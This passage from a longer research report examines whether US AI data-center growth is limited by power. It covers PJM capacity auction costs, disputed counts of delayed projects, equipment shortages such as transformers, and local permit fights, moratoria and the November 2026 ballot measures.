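The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates the effect of data centers by calculating what each auction would have cost without their load. It attributes $6.3 billion of the July 2026 auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, or 38 percent. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion to them, or 46 percent, according to Utility Dive.

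Those estimates leave much unexplained. Even without data centers, the July auction would have cost about $10.1 billion, more than four times the total for 2024/25. The price floor of about $175 in the same agreement may account for part of that, since the same amount of capacity would have cost $8.8 billion at that price. Supply had also tightened. Plant owners offered 22,000 MW more than PJM needed for 2022/23, but only about 1,000 MW more for 2025/26. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission blames a long run of plant closures and slow replacement as well as new load. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* likewise cites both data centers and global supply chain problems.

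PJM's market monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centers, including $6.2 billion for ones not yet built, according to Utility Dive. PJM (2025) said its peak forecast had risen by about 5,250 MW since the previous auction, with data centers accounting for nearly 5,100 MW. Its executive vice president, Stu Bresler, said that "data centers' demand for electricity continues to far outstrip new supply". But the auction mostly measured expected demand, so it could show that supply was short only if the forecast was right.

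According to the American Public Power Association, the monitor recommends that new data centers bring their own generation. This would limit or remove the effect of uncertain forecasts on other customers' bills, but data centers already running would still affect those bills.

SemiAnalysis instead blames the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt that model and argue that PJM's version undercounts existing plants by about 4 GW, because it ignores the extra output of gas turbines in cold air and the work that owners have done to protect plants since a severe winter storm in 2022. They estimate that the error cost customers about $12 billion over two delivery years. For 2025/26, a better model would have saved $6.7 billion, nearly all of it through a lower price, since PJM would have bought only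 14 MW less capacity.

SemiAnalysis sells its reconstruction to clients, many of whom are likely to welcome an explanation that clears data centers of blame. Its claim contradicts the monitor's less directly than it seems to. In a market this tight, either 4 GW more supply or 4 GW less forecast load would have lowered the price sharply. Both sides can therefore be right that prices would have been far lower without the factor they blame, so their estimates can't simply be added together.

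PJM has begun to check the forecasts more strictly (PJM, 2026). For the forecast due in January 2027, utilities must give the contract status of each project and ask customers whether they have filed the same request elsewhere. Load expected in the next few years needs a firm commitment, such as a construction contract. PJM also hired the consultancy Charles River Associates to study data-center demand independently.

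PJM plans a special purchase, known as the backstop, to fill the 6.8 GW gap left by the July auction. But utilities have since lowered their forecasts for large loads. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase could now be as small as 630 MW, which would be a drop of more than 90 percent in a few months (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

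If Jefferies is right, most of the shortage that PJM announced in July existed only in the forecasts. But the figure is the low end of what the analysts thought possible, and delayed projects may account for some of the reduction. Utilities may also have a new reason to report less load. Under the plan PJM (2026) described in October, regions with more growth in firm large load would pay more of the cost of the backstop. The backstop could pay plants an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day for as long as 15 years.

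PJM scheduled its next regular auction for December 2026, a month before it publishes the new forecast. In November, the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay the auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily and threaten reliability (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

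Capacity is also only part of the cost of electricity. Wholesale power costs in PJM rose 46 percent to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 that the monitor had reviewed by late August, and data-center load made up 9 percent of that total (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). This share is much lower than the monitor's 38 or 46 percent partly because the total includes energy as well as capacity.

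### Texas has no such auction

The operator of the main Texas grid doesn't buy capacity years ahead. Power plants there earn money mostly by selling electricity, at prices that can rise steeply when supply is short. An owner who expects many new data centers can build a plant and hope for those high prices, but loses money if the data centers don't come.

An inflated forecast therefore does less immediate damage in Texas, because the 474 GW of requests there, however few are real, don't enter an auction that raises the price paid to every existing plant. In PJM, a forecast for 2028 can set a price in 2026 that customers must pay from June 2028, whether or not the data centers open. Texans can still end up paying for transmission lines built for customers who never arrive.

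Because Texas has no capacity price, the two grids also can't be compared on that measure. PJM's $325 price is not evidence that it has less spare power than Texas, and Texas could run short without a rise in any capacity price. PJM is itself considering a transition toward relying on the energy market, one of three paths it set out in May 2026, according to Lahvis and colleagues.

### Capacity prices and idle chips

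High capacity prices are decent evidence that PJM expects too few power plants at the peak, so they give some support to the view that the United States generates too little electricity. But they cover one region and depend on a forecast that utilities have since cut. They are also set for future years. The July 2026 price is for the year that begins in June 2028, so it can't explain why chips were in storage in 2025 or 2026.

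The 6.8 GW gap would be enough to run about 2.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, but this doesn't mean those chips are held back, because a shortfall in the auction doesn't disconnect anyone. PJM writes that it may still be able to serve all of its load, but with slimmer reserves and more risk. Homes, factories and data centers share that risk.

The capacity price is also too low to stop a data center project. At $325 per megawatt-day, a 1 GW site would pay about $110 million a year for capacity, while building and equipping it costs roughly $25 billion. At the simulated price of $555, the site would pay about $190 million a year. Households may notice their share of the increase, but a company that has already bought the chips is unlikely to leave them unused to avoid the capacity charge.

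The capacity price also doesn't measure the wait for a grid connection. A data center in Dominion's territory may wait up to seven years for supply, yet the price there in the July auction was the same $325 as everywhere else in PJM. The price cap isn't the only reason, because in PJM's simulation without it, Dominion's territory still paid no premium for 2028/29, while the Chicago area did. The auction tests whether power plants can deliver enough electricity to each large zone, so its price doesn't reflect whether a particular substation has a transformer.

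PJM buys capacity for the load it forecasts, so capacity prices would have been high even if chips had been the limit all along. If London Economics International had been right about chip supply, customers would have paid the same prices for data centers that had no chips to run.

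## How many data centers ran late, and why

A data center that opens late reduces the number of chips that can run now, whereas load forecasts and capacity prices concern future years. In spring 2026, many news outlets reported that half of the US data centers planned for that year faced delay or cancellation. The number came from Sightline Climate, which tracks energy and infrastructure projects, but Sightline's own forecast was milder and covered the whole world.

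### What Sightline counted

*Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) gave the original figures on February 24. Sightline was tracking 777 projects of more than 50 MW announced since 2024, totaling 190 GW. Developers planned to open about 140 of them in 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 16 GW. About 5 GW of that was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although such projects usually take 12 to 18 months to build. Wang expected 30 to 50 percent of the capacity planned for 2026 to be late.

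Sightline Climate uses software to collect public signals, such as announcements, permits and grid-connection dates, which its analysts then sort. A project stays in the "announced" class until it passes a further milestone. This works best for developers that publish their progress, such as QTS. Latitude Media reports that about a quarter of QTS's nearly 5 GW was still under construction after the promised date at the end of 2025. Amazon, Meta and the partners in OpenAI's Stargate program don't share their timelines, so "announced" may only mean that Sightline found no public sign of work on their projects.

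The forecast delay rate of 30 to 50 percent is lower than the count alone would suggest. If only the 5 GW under construction had opened in 2026, 69 percent of the capacity would have been late. The forecast implies that 8 to 11 GW opens on time, including 3 to 6 GW on which Sightline could see no work in February. Either those projects would have to be built unusually fast, or Sightline was missing some construction.

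Wang based the range partly on the record for 2025, when 26 percent of expected capacity slipped and developers of another 10 percent of projects moved their dates without much notice. OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) cites the same report for the claim that 26 percent of 110 projects, or about 29, were late. The share of capacity delayed and the share of projects delayed would match only by coincidence, because one gigawatt campus has as much capacity as twenty 50 MW buildings.

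### How "30 to 50 percent late" became "half canceled"

Semafor reported the forecast without its uncertainty on the day it came out. Its article *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) said that power constraints and possible equipment shortages were "set to" delay 30 to 50 percent of projects.

The idea that delays can mean cancellation came partly from Sightline. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) cites Wang's view that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead. But Sightline had found only nine canceled projects, about 1 percent of the 777, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*.

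In April, Bloomberg used Sightline's data to report that about 12 GW of American capacity was due in 2026 and that about 5 GW of it was under construction. The article was about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes how, within days, other outlets turned it into a story about cancellations. One example is KSST Radio's *Half of Planned U.S. Data Centers for 2026 Delayed or Canceled* (2026). TechSpot applied the 30 to 50 percent figure to the United States but paired it with the world totals of 140 projects and 16 GW.

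By May, the credit insurer Allianz Trade was blaming grid connections for the delay or cancellation of about half of the 12 GW, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Sightline had also named local opposition and equipment shortages. In late July, Patrizio (2026) repeated the February numbers in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, presenting them as a recent outlook from a firm called Currence. The figure of 5 GW under construction was five months old by then, and developers could have started much more in that time.

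### The rebuttal from satellite images

SemiAnalysis trained a model on hundreds of thousands of satellite images to recognize data-center construction. It counted more than 5 GW under construction on the two largest hyperscalers' own sites alone, and other developers were building many gigawatts more. SemiAnalysis's Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros conclude that Sightline's construction figure is too low by multiples.

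SemiAnalysis also argues that most of the supposedly late capacity was never going to open in 2026. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due that year, but satellite images show no work at the site. In San Marcos, Texas, the developer Cloudburst planned to open 50 MW of an eventual 1.2 GW in 2026, but some public trackers list the whole 1.2 GW for that year. SemiAnalysis expects early-stage projects like these to open in 2028 or later. Its forecast of the capacity hyperscalers would have built for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent in six months.

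That stability is weak evidence, because an unchanged forecast can still be wrong and SemiAnalysis sells this one. The comparison with the two hyperscalers also weakens Sightline's 5 GW count less than it seems to, because that count covers only capacity due in 2026, and Knuhtsen and colleagues don't say when the hyperscalers' capacity was due. TechSpot reports that Sightline counted nearly 10 GW more under construction for 2027.

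Other counts support SemiAnalysis better. Vincent reports that CBRE found a record 7.5 GW under construction in the eight main North American markets in the first half of 2026. In June, Jefferies counted 12 GW under construction out of 24 GW due in the United States that year, according to The Register.

| Count | Scope | Due in 2026 | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, February | World, projects above 50 MW announced since 2024 | 16 GW | 5 GW, all due in 2026 |
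| Jefferies, June | United States | 24 GW | 12 GW, all due in 2026 |
| CBRE, first half of 2026 | Eight North American markets, mainly space for lease | Not given | 7.5 GW, any opening date |
| SemiAnalysis, June | North America, from images and filings | 21 GW in the United States | More than 5 GW at two companies alone |

Sightline and Jefferies both found that about half or less of the year's capacity was under construction. Jefferies counted more than twice as many gigawatts, partly because the two counts were made four months apart.

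Counts of late projects can also overstate delays when a campus opens in stages. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes a study by the satellite-data firm SynMax, which found that 40 percent of American projects due in 2026 might be late. One was a 1.4 GW campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, supposedly due in the second half of 2026. In early April, only one of its buildings showed signs of work. But according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), the developer had promised only the first of ten buildings for late 2026, with the rest to follow by the end of 2028. SynMax thought even this building would more realistically arrive in 2027, which would delay roughly 140 MW of the campus's 1.4 GW.

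### What had opened by late 2026

Completed data centers are a better test than construction sites. Axios reports that Sightline put completed capacity in 2025 at nearly 6 GW worldwide. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), which uses site records from the data firm Aterio, gives 8.5 GW for the United States alone.

Company figures also suggest that Sightline missed a lot of new capacity. Amazon added 3.8 GW in the twelve months to autumn 2025, and Microsoft added nearly 1 GW in the last quarter of that year, according to Nadella, quoted in Channel Dive. Together, these additions equal about four-fifths of Sightline's world total, which leaves little for Google, Meta, Oracle, xAI and all of China. Part of the gap exists because Sightline excludes small projects and those announced before 2024.

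There is no full count for 2026 yet. Goldman Sachs put American additions at 2.2 GW in the first quarter, and Microsoft added another gigawatt between April and June. In July, Jassy said Amazon was on pace to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*. If Microsoft added a gigawatt every quarter of 2026 and Amazon repeated its 2025 additions, the two alone would add about 8 GW, which is the low end of what Sightline's forecast implied for the whole world.

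SemiAnalysis therefore estimated more accurately how much was being built. Its estimate that the US would add 21 GW in 2026 may still prove too high, since reaching it would require almost 19 GW in the last nine months of the year. Goldman Sachs expected about 13.6 GW for the full year.

Sightline was more accurate about the share of projects that run late. In Aterio's records, about 72 percent of data centers due within the next four quarters opened on time. Goldman Sachs expected about 60 percent to do so in the coming year, after allowing for developers who apply in several regions at once, shortages of equipment and labor, and long construction times. That would leave about 40 percent late, which is within Sightline's range. Construction can reach record levels even if that many projects are late.

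### Abilene's eight buildings

The best-documented site is Abilene, the first in the $500 billion Stargate program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The developer Crusoe is responsible for the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) dates the start of each building from satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements:

| Buildings | In operation | Total IT capacity |
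|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late September 2025 | 103 MW |
| 2 | Late December 2025 | 206 MW |
| 3 and 4 | Late May 2026 (estimate) | 412 MW |
| 5 and 6 | By September 10, 2026 | 618 MW |
| 7 and 8 | Early November 2026 (estimate) | 824 MW |

The total corresponds to about 1.2 GW for the whole site, including cooling and power losses. The Information reported in late 2025 that this capacity should be ready by mid-2026. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the last two buildings were four or five months late. The companies don't seem to have explained the delay. OpenAI said in the spring that its Texas sites were on schedule.

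Power was probably not the main problem at buildings 3 and 4, which looked finished on March 24 but apparently did not start operating until May. Cleanview reports that Crusoe had completed 360 MW of gas generation on the site in January. With an older 200 MW substation, that made 560 MW, close to the roughly 600 MW that four buildings need by Epoch AI's conversion. A 1 GW substation looked nearly complete in January and complete in July, so it could have affected the later buildings.

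Epoch AI at first thought buildings 3 and 4 were already running in April, but changed its assessment on April 22 after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was operational, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Satellite images can show roofs, chillers and parked cars, but not whether the servers inside work. SemiAnalysis faces the same difficulty when it uses images to judge how soon a building will open.

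Abilene's grid limit applies to further growth. Oracle's Larry Ellison had said the site could expand to as many as 20 buildings, but people involved in the project told The Information that the Texas grid could supply only eight until new transmission lines were in place, which would take several years.

In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the campus from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW. Sightline Climate attributes this to a dispute over financing, OpenAI's changing forecasts of its needs, and winter weather that damaged the liquid cooling and shut the site down for a few days in January. Sightline's co-founder Mark Taylor added that OpenAI wanted Nvidia's next generation of chips in a data center designed for them. None of these reasons involves a power shortage. Microsoft then joined Crusoe to develop a 900 MW site next door, so the grid limit did not stop growth there. Cleanview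 lists about 1,180 MW of gas turbines for Crusoe's campus, which would let it expand without waiting for the lines.

### Late suppliers, redesigns and weather

CoreWeave, which rents out cloud GPUs, depended on the developer Core Scientific for its site in Denton, Texas. In late 2024, Core Scientific planned to start handing over capacity by mid-2025. In its next quarterly report, it described permit problems, which it said it had resolved, and promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025. It also had to redesign equipment because Nvidia had changed the GB200. By the summer, it was blaming weather and construction for delays. Satellite images from October 29 showed several buildings without chillers, and Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that Core Scientific would miss its target. They suspect that a transformer explosion contributed. Nothing in their account suggests that the grid was short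 of power.

At a planned 300 MW campus in New Jersey, the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 100 MW by the end of 2025, but about 25 MW was running in mid-December. The shell went up quickly, but suppliers delivered equipment late, and installing the electrical and cooling systems took much longer than the building work. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 50 MW was complete in January or February 2026, ten or eleven months after the announcement, which they consider very fast by industry standards. The project was late mainly because DataOne, which had never built a data center in the United States, had promised the first 50 MW in four months.

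Skilled workers are also scarce. Construction executives say sites lack electricians and pipefitters, according to Tom's Hardware. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* puts the shortage across the construction industry at 439,000 workers.

Some projects run late because of money. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that a $1 billion data center planned in Kenya by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 was delayed in May 2026 because the companies and the government could not agree on guaranteed payments for capacity. The site was to run on geothermal power, so electricity was available in principle, but the project had no secure source of revenue.

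### Cases where energy was the problem

*AI Data Centers Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that in October the Australian operator NEXTDC removed about A$140 million of contracts at its M3 site from its forecast for the 2027 financial year because its power line had stalled. NEXTDC had customers for the space but couldn't supply them from the grid in time.

Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is meant to run on its own gas-fired power, which avoids the queue for a grid connection but may still leave it waiting for fuel. Oracle first planned to use turbines, but had trouble getting air permits and switched to fuel cells in April 2026. The fuel cells need a new gas pipeline, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of its route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expected no power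 there until 2029.

### How many delays come from power?

Nobody seems to have published a count of late projects by cause. Sightline lists power, permits and construction as causes but doesn't give the share of delays due to each. Goldman Sachs writes that supply-chain and labor shortages are the most common causes. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, September 2026) lists local opposition and shortages of labor and equipment as the main threats to large projects.

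Among the late or abandoned projects above, only NEXTDC's clearly lacked grid supply, and only New Mexico's lacked fuel. The problems in Denton, New Jersey and Kenya, and with the abandoned Abilene expansion, had other causes. The sample is too small to give a percentage, and it favors companies whose plans investors follow closely. The cause of the largest recent example, the capacity that other companies delivered late to Microsoft in autumn 2026, isn't public.

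These cases also understate the effect of slow grid connections. A developer who can't get a date from the utility usually doesn't set an opening date, so the project never counts as late. Santa Clara's empty buildings are an exception because their owners built before the power was certain. More often, developers build elsewhere. Vincent reports that capacity under construction rose by 52 percent in Atlanta in a year, to 2.9 GW, but by only 16.5 percent in Northern Virginia, where CBRE names land, permits and power as constraints. Slow connections in Virginia therefore lead to more construction in Georgia, but to few recorded delays.

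### Transformers and switchgear

A large data center needs high-voltage transformers at its substation and many smaller ones near the servers. It also needs switchgear, the breakers and switches that route electricity and cut it off when something fails. Without this equipment, a site can't use power from the grid or from its own plant. An OpenAI manager told The Information that transformers were so hard to get that the company had almost considered assembling its own.

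In early 2026, Introl reported that buyers waited 128 to 144 weeks for large power transformers and 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear. A developer who ordered a transformer on the first day of an 18-month project would finish the building 11 to 15 months before the transformer arrived. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that by June, waiting times had been fairly stable for a year, but most critical equipment still took more than a year to arrive.

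A single missing part can delay a whole transformer. The tap changers that adjust a transformer's voltage need bushings, which are insulated fittings that carry the current. Knuhtsen and colleagues report quoted waits of three to five years for bushings from one supplier, Reinhausen. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have no free slots on their main equipment lines for three to four years. New factories are slow to add capacity. Hitachi Energy announced one in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

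Large companies get around much of this by paying in advance and ordering equipment well before construction starts. Some buy from Chinese manufacturers. Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI probably uses transformers or breakers from one of them, Sieyuan. Others order prefabricated modules, which also need fewer electricians on site. Smaller developers can't always afford the deposits, which may be one reason delays are worst among smaller and newer companies, as Wang told Latitude Media.

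The transformer shortage is arguably a power limit. A site without a transformer can't power its chips. New power plants and transmission lines need transformers too, so the shortage also slows growth in the electricity supply.

Factories are not making enough equipment, and more power plants would not fix that. Faster permits for those plants could even lengthen the wait, because the plants would compete for the same equipment. The shortage is therefore better described as a manufacturing limit, even though developers experience it as a lack of power.

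It is also unclear whether this limit held back the whole industry. If a buyer drops out, the manufacturer gives that slot to the next buyer, so a delay at one site can speed up another. High profits at the equipment makers are a sign of real scarcity, and Knuhtsen and colleagues put margins at Vertiv and Schneider above 20 percent. But while these waits lasted, American data-center additions rose from 6.4 GW in 2024 to 8.5 GW in 2025, according to Goldman Sachs.

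## Permits and local opposition

Data centers also need permission to build. If local boards refused enough of them, the "power shortage" would actually be a shortage of approved sites, caused by disputes over land use. Opposition grew in 2026, and by November New York had paused permits for large data centers and voters in dozens of towns had opposed them.

### Who has to approve a data center

Zoning rules set what an owner may build on a piece of land. If they don't allow a data center, the developer asks for a rezoning. A planning commission usually holds hearings and advises the elected council or county board, which makes the decision. Some places allow data centers only with a conditional use permit. Planners also check a detailed site plan showing the buildings, roads and drainage. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* points out that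 even a supportive White House has little control over most of these decisions because they are local.

| Approval | Who decides | Example of the time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | City council or county board | Fort Worth: the council said yes two months after its zoning commission said no |
| Conditional use permit | Planning commission, with appeal to the council | Santa Clara: refusal in March 2024, approval on appeal in August |
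| Site plan | Planning staff or commission | Warrenton, Virginia: approval in April 2024, then a court-ordered halt of at least a year |
| Substations and power lines | State utility commission | Fairfax County, Virginia: no decision six months after the county approved the building |
| Air permit for turbines and backup generators | State or local air agency | Up to a year from a complete application for the largest sources, under the federal Clean Air Act |
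| Water, sewer and stormwater | Local utility and state agencies | Bethlehem, Pennsylvania: no building permits until the state approves the plans |

*New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) describes the Bethlehem case, and the other local cases come from Data Center Watch. There don't seem to be national averages for any of these steps, and contested projects like these probably take longer than routine ones. Even so, most waits lasted months, while a large transformer takes more than two years to arrive and a grid connection in Northern Virginia can take seven. Developers can also seek several approvals while their equipment is on order. Permits are therefore unlikely to determine when a project opens unless a board rejects the project or opponents sue.

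### Data Center Watch's totals

The most widely quoted counts of stopped projects come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Its researchers search local news, government filings, petitions and social media. They call a project "blocked" if officials refuse it or the developer withdraws it because of opposition, and "delayed" if opposition disrupts its schedule but the developer is still seeking approval.

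| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| April–June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | "Dozens" | $152 or $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The figures after the first row come from three Data Center Watch reports (*Q2 2025 UPDATE*, *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* and *Q1 2026*) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*. The *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives both totals for 2025.

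Data Center Watch charged $2,500 for its full report on the second quarter of 2025, so it benefits when developers and investors worry about opposition. But it published the sixteen cases behind its first total, so that total is easy to check. It also warns that blaming delays on opposition alone oversimplifies their causes.

The dollar totals overstate lost capacity, partly because most of the money was for projects that were only delayed. These made up $46 billion of the first $64 billion. One of them, in Santa Clara, was approved after a five-month delay. But some delays do lead to lost capacity. The largest delayed project was the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia. S&P Global reports that QTS, one of its two developers, abandoned its plans there in July 2026 after protests and lawsuits.

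The totals also include money that developers would have spent over many years. The first list includes both a cost and a capacity for two projects, $500 million for 50 MW and $3 billion for 300 MW, which both work out to $10 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the $198 billion for the first half of 2026 would pay for about 20 GW, nearly as much as SemiAnalysis expected the whole country to add that year. But a large campus can take more than a decade to complete, so only a small part of that 20 GW would have opened in 2026 or 2027.

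Heatmap Pro, a research service that counts only cancellations, found much less lost capacity in 2025 than Data Center Watch, whose $156 billion estimate would be about 16 GW. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* reports that Heatmap Pro counted at least 25 canceled projects totaling 4.7 GW, up from six projects in 2024. Even that count is well above the nine cancellations that Sightline Climate had found worldwide by February 2026, which suggests that Sightline missed many.

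The counts for 2026 are higher and less consistent. *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports that Heatmap Pro had counted more than $260 billion in cancellations that year by early October. Another tracker, Relae, counted 16 projects stopped in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in that quarter at $64 billion. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's total since 2024 as "$271 million", which is almost certainly a slip for billion. If so, Heatmap Pro found nearly as much canceled investment in nine months as Relae found in almost three years. Both trackers show cancellations rising, but their dollar figures are too inconsistent to show how much computing capacity was lost.

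### How Tract lost one site and found a bigger one

One project accounts for $14 billion of the $18 billion that Data Center Watch first listed as blocked. In November 2023, Tract, a Denver company that prepares land for data centers, asked to rezone about 1,000 acres west of Phoenix. ABC15's *$14 billion West Valley data center project request withdrawn* describes a plan for up to 30 buildings with 5.6 million square feet of floor space. Construction would have started in 2025 and lasted 15 to 18 years.

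According to DCD, planning staff in the nearby cities of Goodyear and Buckeye objected to the height of the buildings, the noise, and the location of Tract's project on a site designated for housing and surrounded by neighborhoods. Residents pressed officials to refuse the rezoning, and some worried about the strain on local resources. Tract withdrew its application in May 2024. Land use decided the case, and neither a lack of grid capacity nor higher household bills was among the main objections.

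Tract's chief executive, Grant van Rooyen, told DCD that the company was moving ahead with other sites in the area. On August 6, three months after the withdrawal, Buckeye's council unanimously backed a $20 billion Tract campus on nearly 2,000 acres, ABC15 reports. The city agreed to repay up to $50 million of infrastructure costs once the campus had generated $60 million in revenue for the city. Tract (2024) said the new site could hold 20 million square feet, more than three times as much as the site it had given up.

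Data Center Watch treats a similar proposal at a nearby site as a separate project, so the original $14 billion stayed in its blocked total. Tract had found a city that wanted its second campus, but it had not secured the electricity when it bought the land. It was still working with the utility on new power infrastructure for up to 1.8 GW. A year later, the Arizona Corporation Commission (2025), the state's utility regulator, still described the campus as a plan.

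### When a permit problem is also a power problem

Other disputes are harder to classify. Heatmap Pro found that residents raised water use in more than 40 percent of the cases it reviewed and also often mentioned energy use, electricity prices and noise, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. One resident quoted by Fortune (2026) in June said the cost of grid improvements goes "to the people, the consumers of the utility" and not to the developer.

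That worry has some basis, since data centers and forecasts of new ones pushed up capacity prices in PJM's region. Scarce power can therefore stop a project indirectly, when tight supply raises bills, residents blame data centers, and the county board votes no. A tracker would list the rejection as local opposition, even though a shortage of power plants helped cause it.

Opponents can also target the power supply instead of the building. In Fairfax County, after the board gave initial approval to Starwood Capital's Plaza 500 data center, neighbors opposed the substation and transmission lines that Dominion needed to serve it, which required approval from a state commission. If the commission refused, Starwood would have permission for a building it couldn't power, and could truthfully cite the grid as the obstacle. Projects with on-site generation are also likely to attract additional opposition,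 according to Data Center Watch. Turbines need air permits, which caused a dispute at xAI's Memphis site and trouble for Oracle in New Mexico.

Local opposition and a shortage of power are separate problems. A resident's fear of higher bills isn't evidence that the grid has run out of capacity, and a town that rejects tall buildings beside houses would probably reject them even if electricity were plentiful. The best evidence that local opposition is a separate limit would be many refused projects that already had a firm offer of power. Data Center Watch doesn't mention such an offer in any of its first sixteen cases, and at least two of those projects needed new substations and lines.

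Local refusals are also a poor explanation for the chips Microsoft had in storage in autumn 2025. Large data centers usually take one to two years to build, so most projects that opponents stopped in 2024 would have opened in 2026 or later.

### Moratoria and the lawsuits against them

A moratorium is a temporary halt on permits or applications, often meant to give officials time to write new rules. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on data centers, which would have covered those above 20 MW until November 2027. According to the Rockefeller Institute, Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project at a former mill in Jay. JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026) reports that critics had argued the bill would push projects into neighboring states.

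On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order pausing state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 MW or more. Her office said the pause would last up to a year, but the order itself sets no such limit (Jones Day, *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). The state had few data centers (Izaguirre, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*, 2026), so the immediate effect on AI computing was small. However, New York had nearly 12 GW of data-center requests in its connection queue in May, according to Linklaters, though many may be speculative.

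Lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bans or pauses by July. According to S&P Global, six of those bills had failed and Maine's governor had vetoed another.

Cities and counties passed their own moratoria, and developers began to sue. They claim that officials exceeded their authority or violated constitutional rights to due process and equal protection, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. The early results are mixed:

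- In Logan County, Illinois, the board approved a 12-month moratorium in May 2026, but the local state's attorney declared it invalid. That put a $5 billion project by the company Hut 8 back on course for a vote, as Olsen (2026), in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*, reports.
- In Gibraltar, Michigan, developers who want to build a 100 MW data center on a former steel site sued over a one-year moratorium (Allnutt (2026), in *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*).
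- In DeKalb County, Georgia, a company is seeking $30 million because it says the county had promised that it could build (WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026)).
- In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a developer's suit, partly because the developer had been inconsistent about which property right it was claiming. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* notes that the dismissal was "without prejudice", so the developer can try again.

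Even the threat of a lawsuit can matter to a small county. *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* (Arauz Peña, 2026) describes legal challenges that make it hard for communities there to slow projects down.

### The ballot measures of November 3

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, 2026, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Some of the measures favored data centers, although CNBC described all of them as restrictions. Giella, citing the election site Ballotpedia, reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026)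 links the results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

Not all of those 40 defeats were bans. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio communities that banned data centers above 25 MW and five that banned them outright. In Illinois, some of the seven measures were only advisory. Voters in Monterey Park, California, passed a ban in June 2026, after the investment firm behind the proposed data center had withdrawn in March, according to Governing.

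The new bans may not stop projects that already have permits. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters supported a ban on data centers above 25 MW while the real-estate company Prologis was building a 250 MW one. The city had confirmed in December 2025 that the zoning allowed it. Prologis says it has spent more than $42 million, and on November 12 it sued, arguing that Ohio law protects permits it has already relied on. The same day, planners in Bethlehem approved a data center 5–0 under the city's old rules, because the developers had applied before stricter ones took effect in October. If courts side with developers like Prologis, the 2026 bans will mainly affect projects that haven't started.

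### Do refusals stop projects or move them?

A refusal in one county doesn't reduce the country's computing capacity if the developer builds in the next one. There seems to be no systematic study of how often that happens. The six projects on Data Center Watch's first blocked list offer a small sample, with what it had recorded by March 2025:

| Project | Value | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
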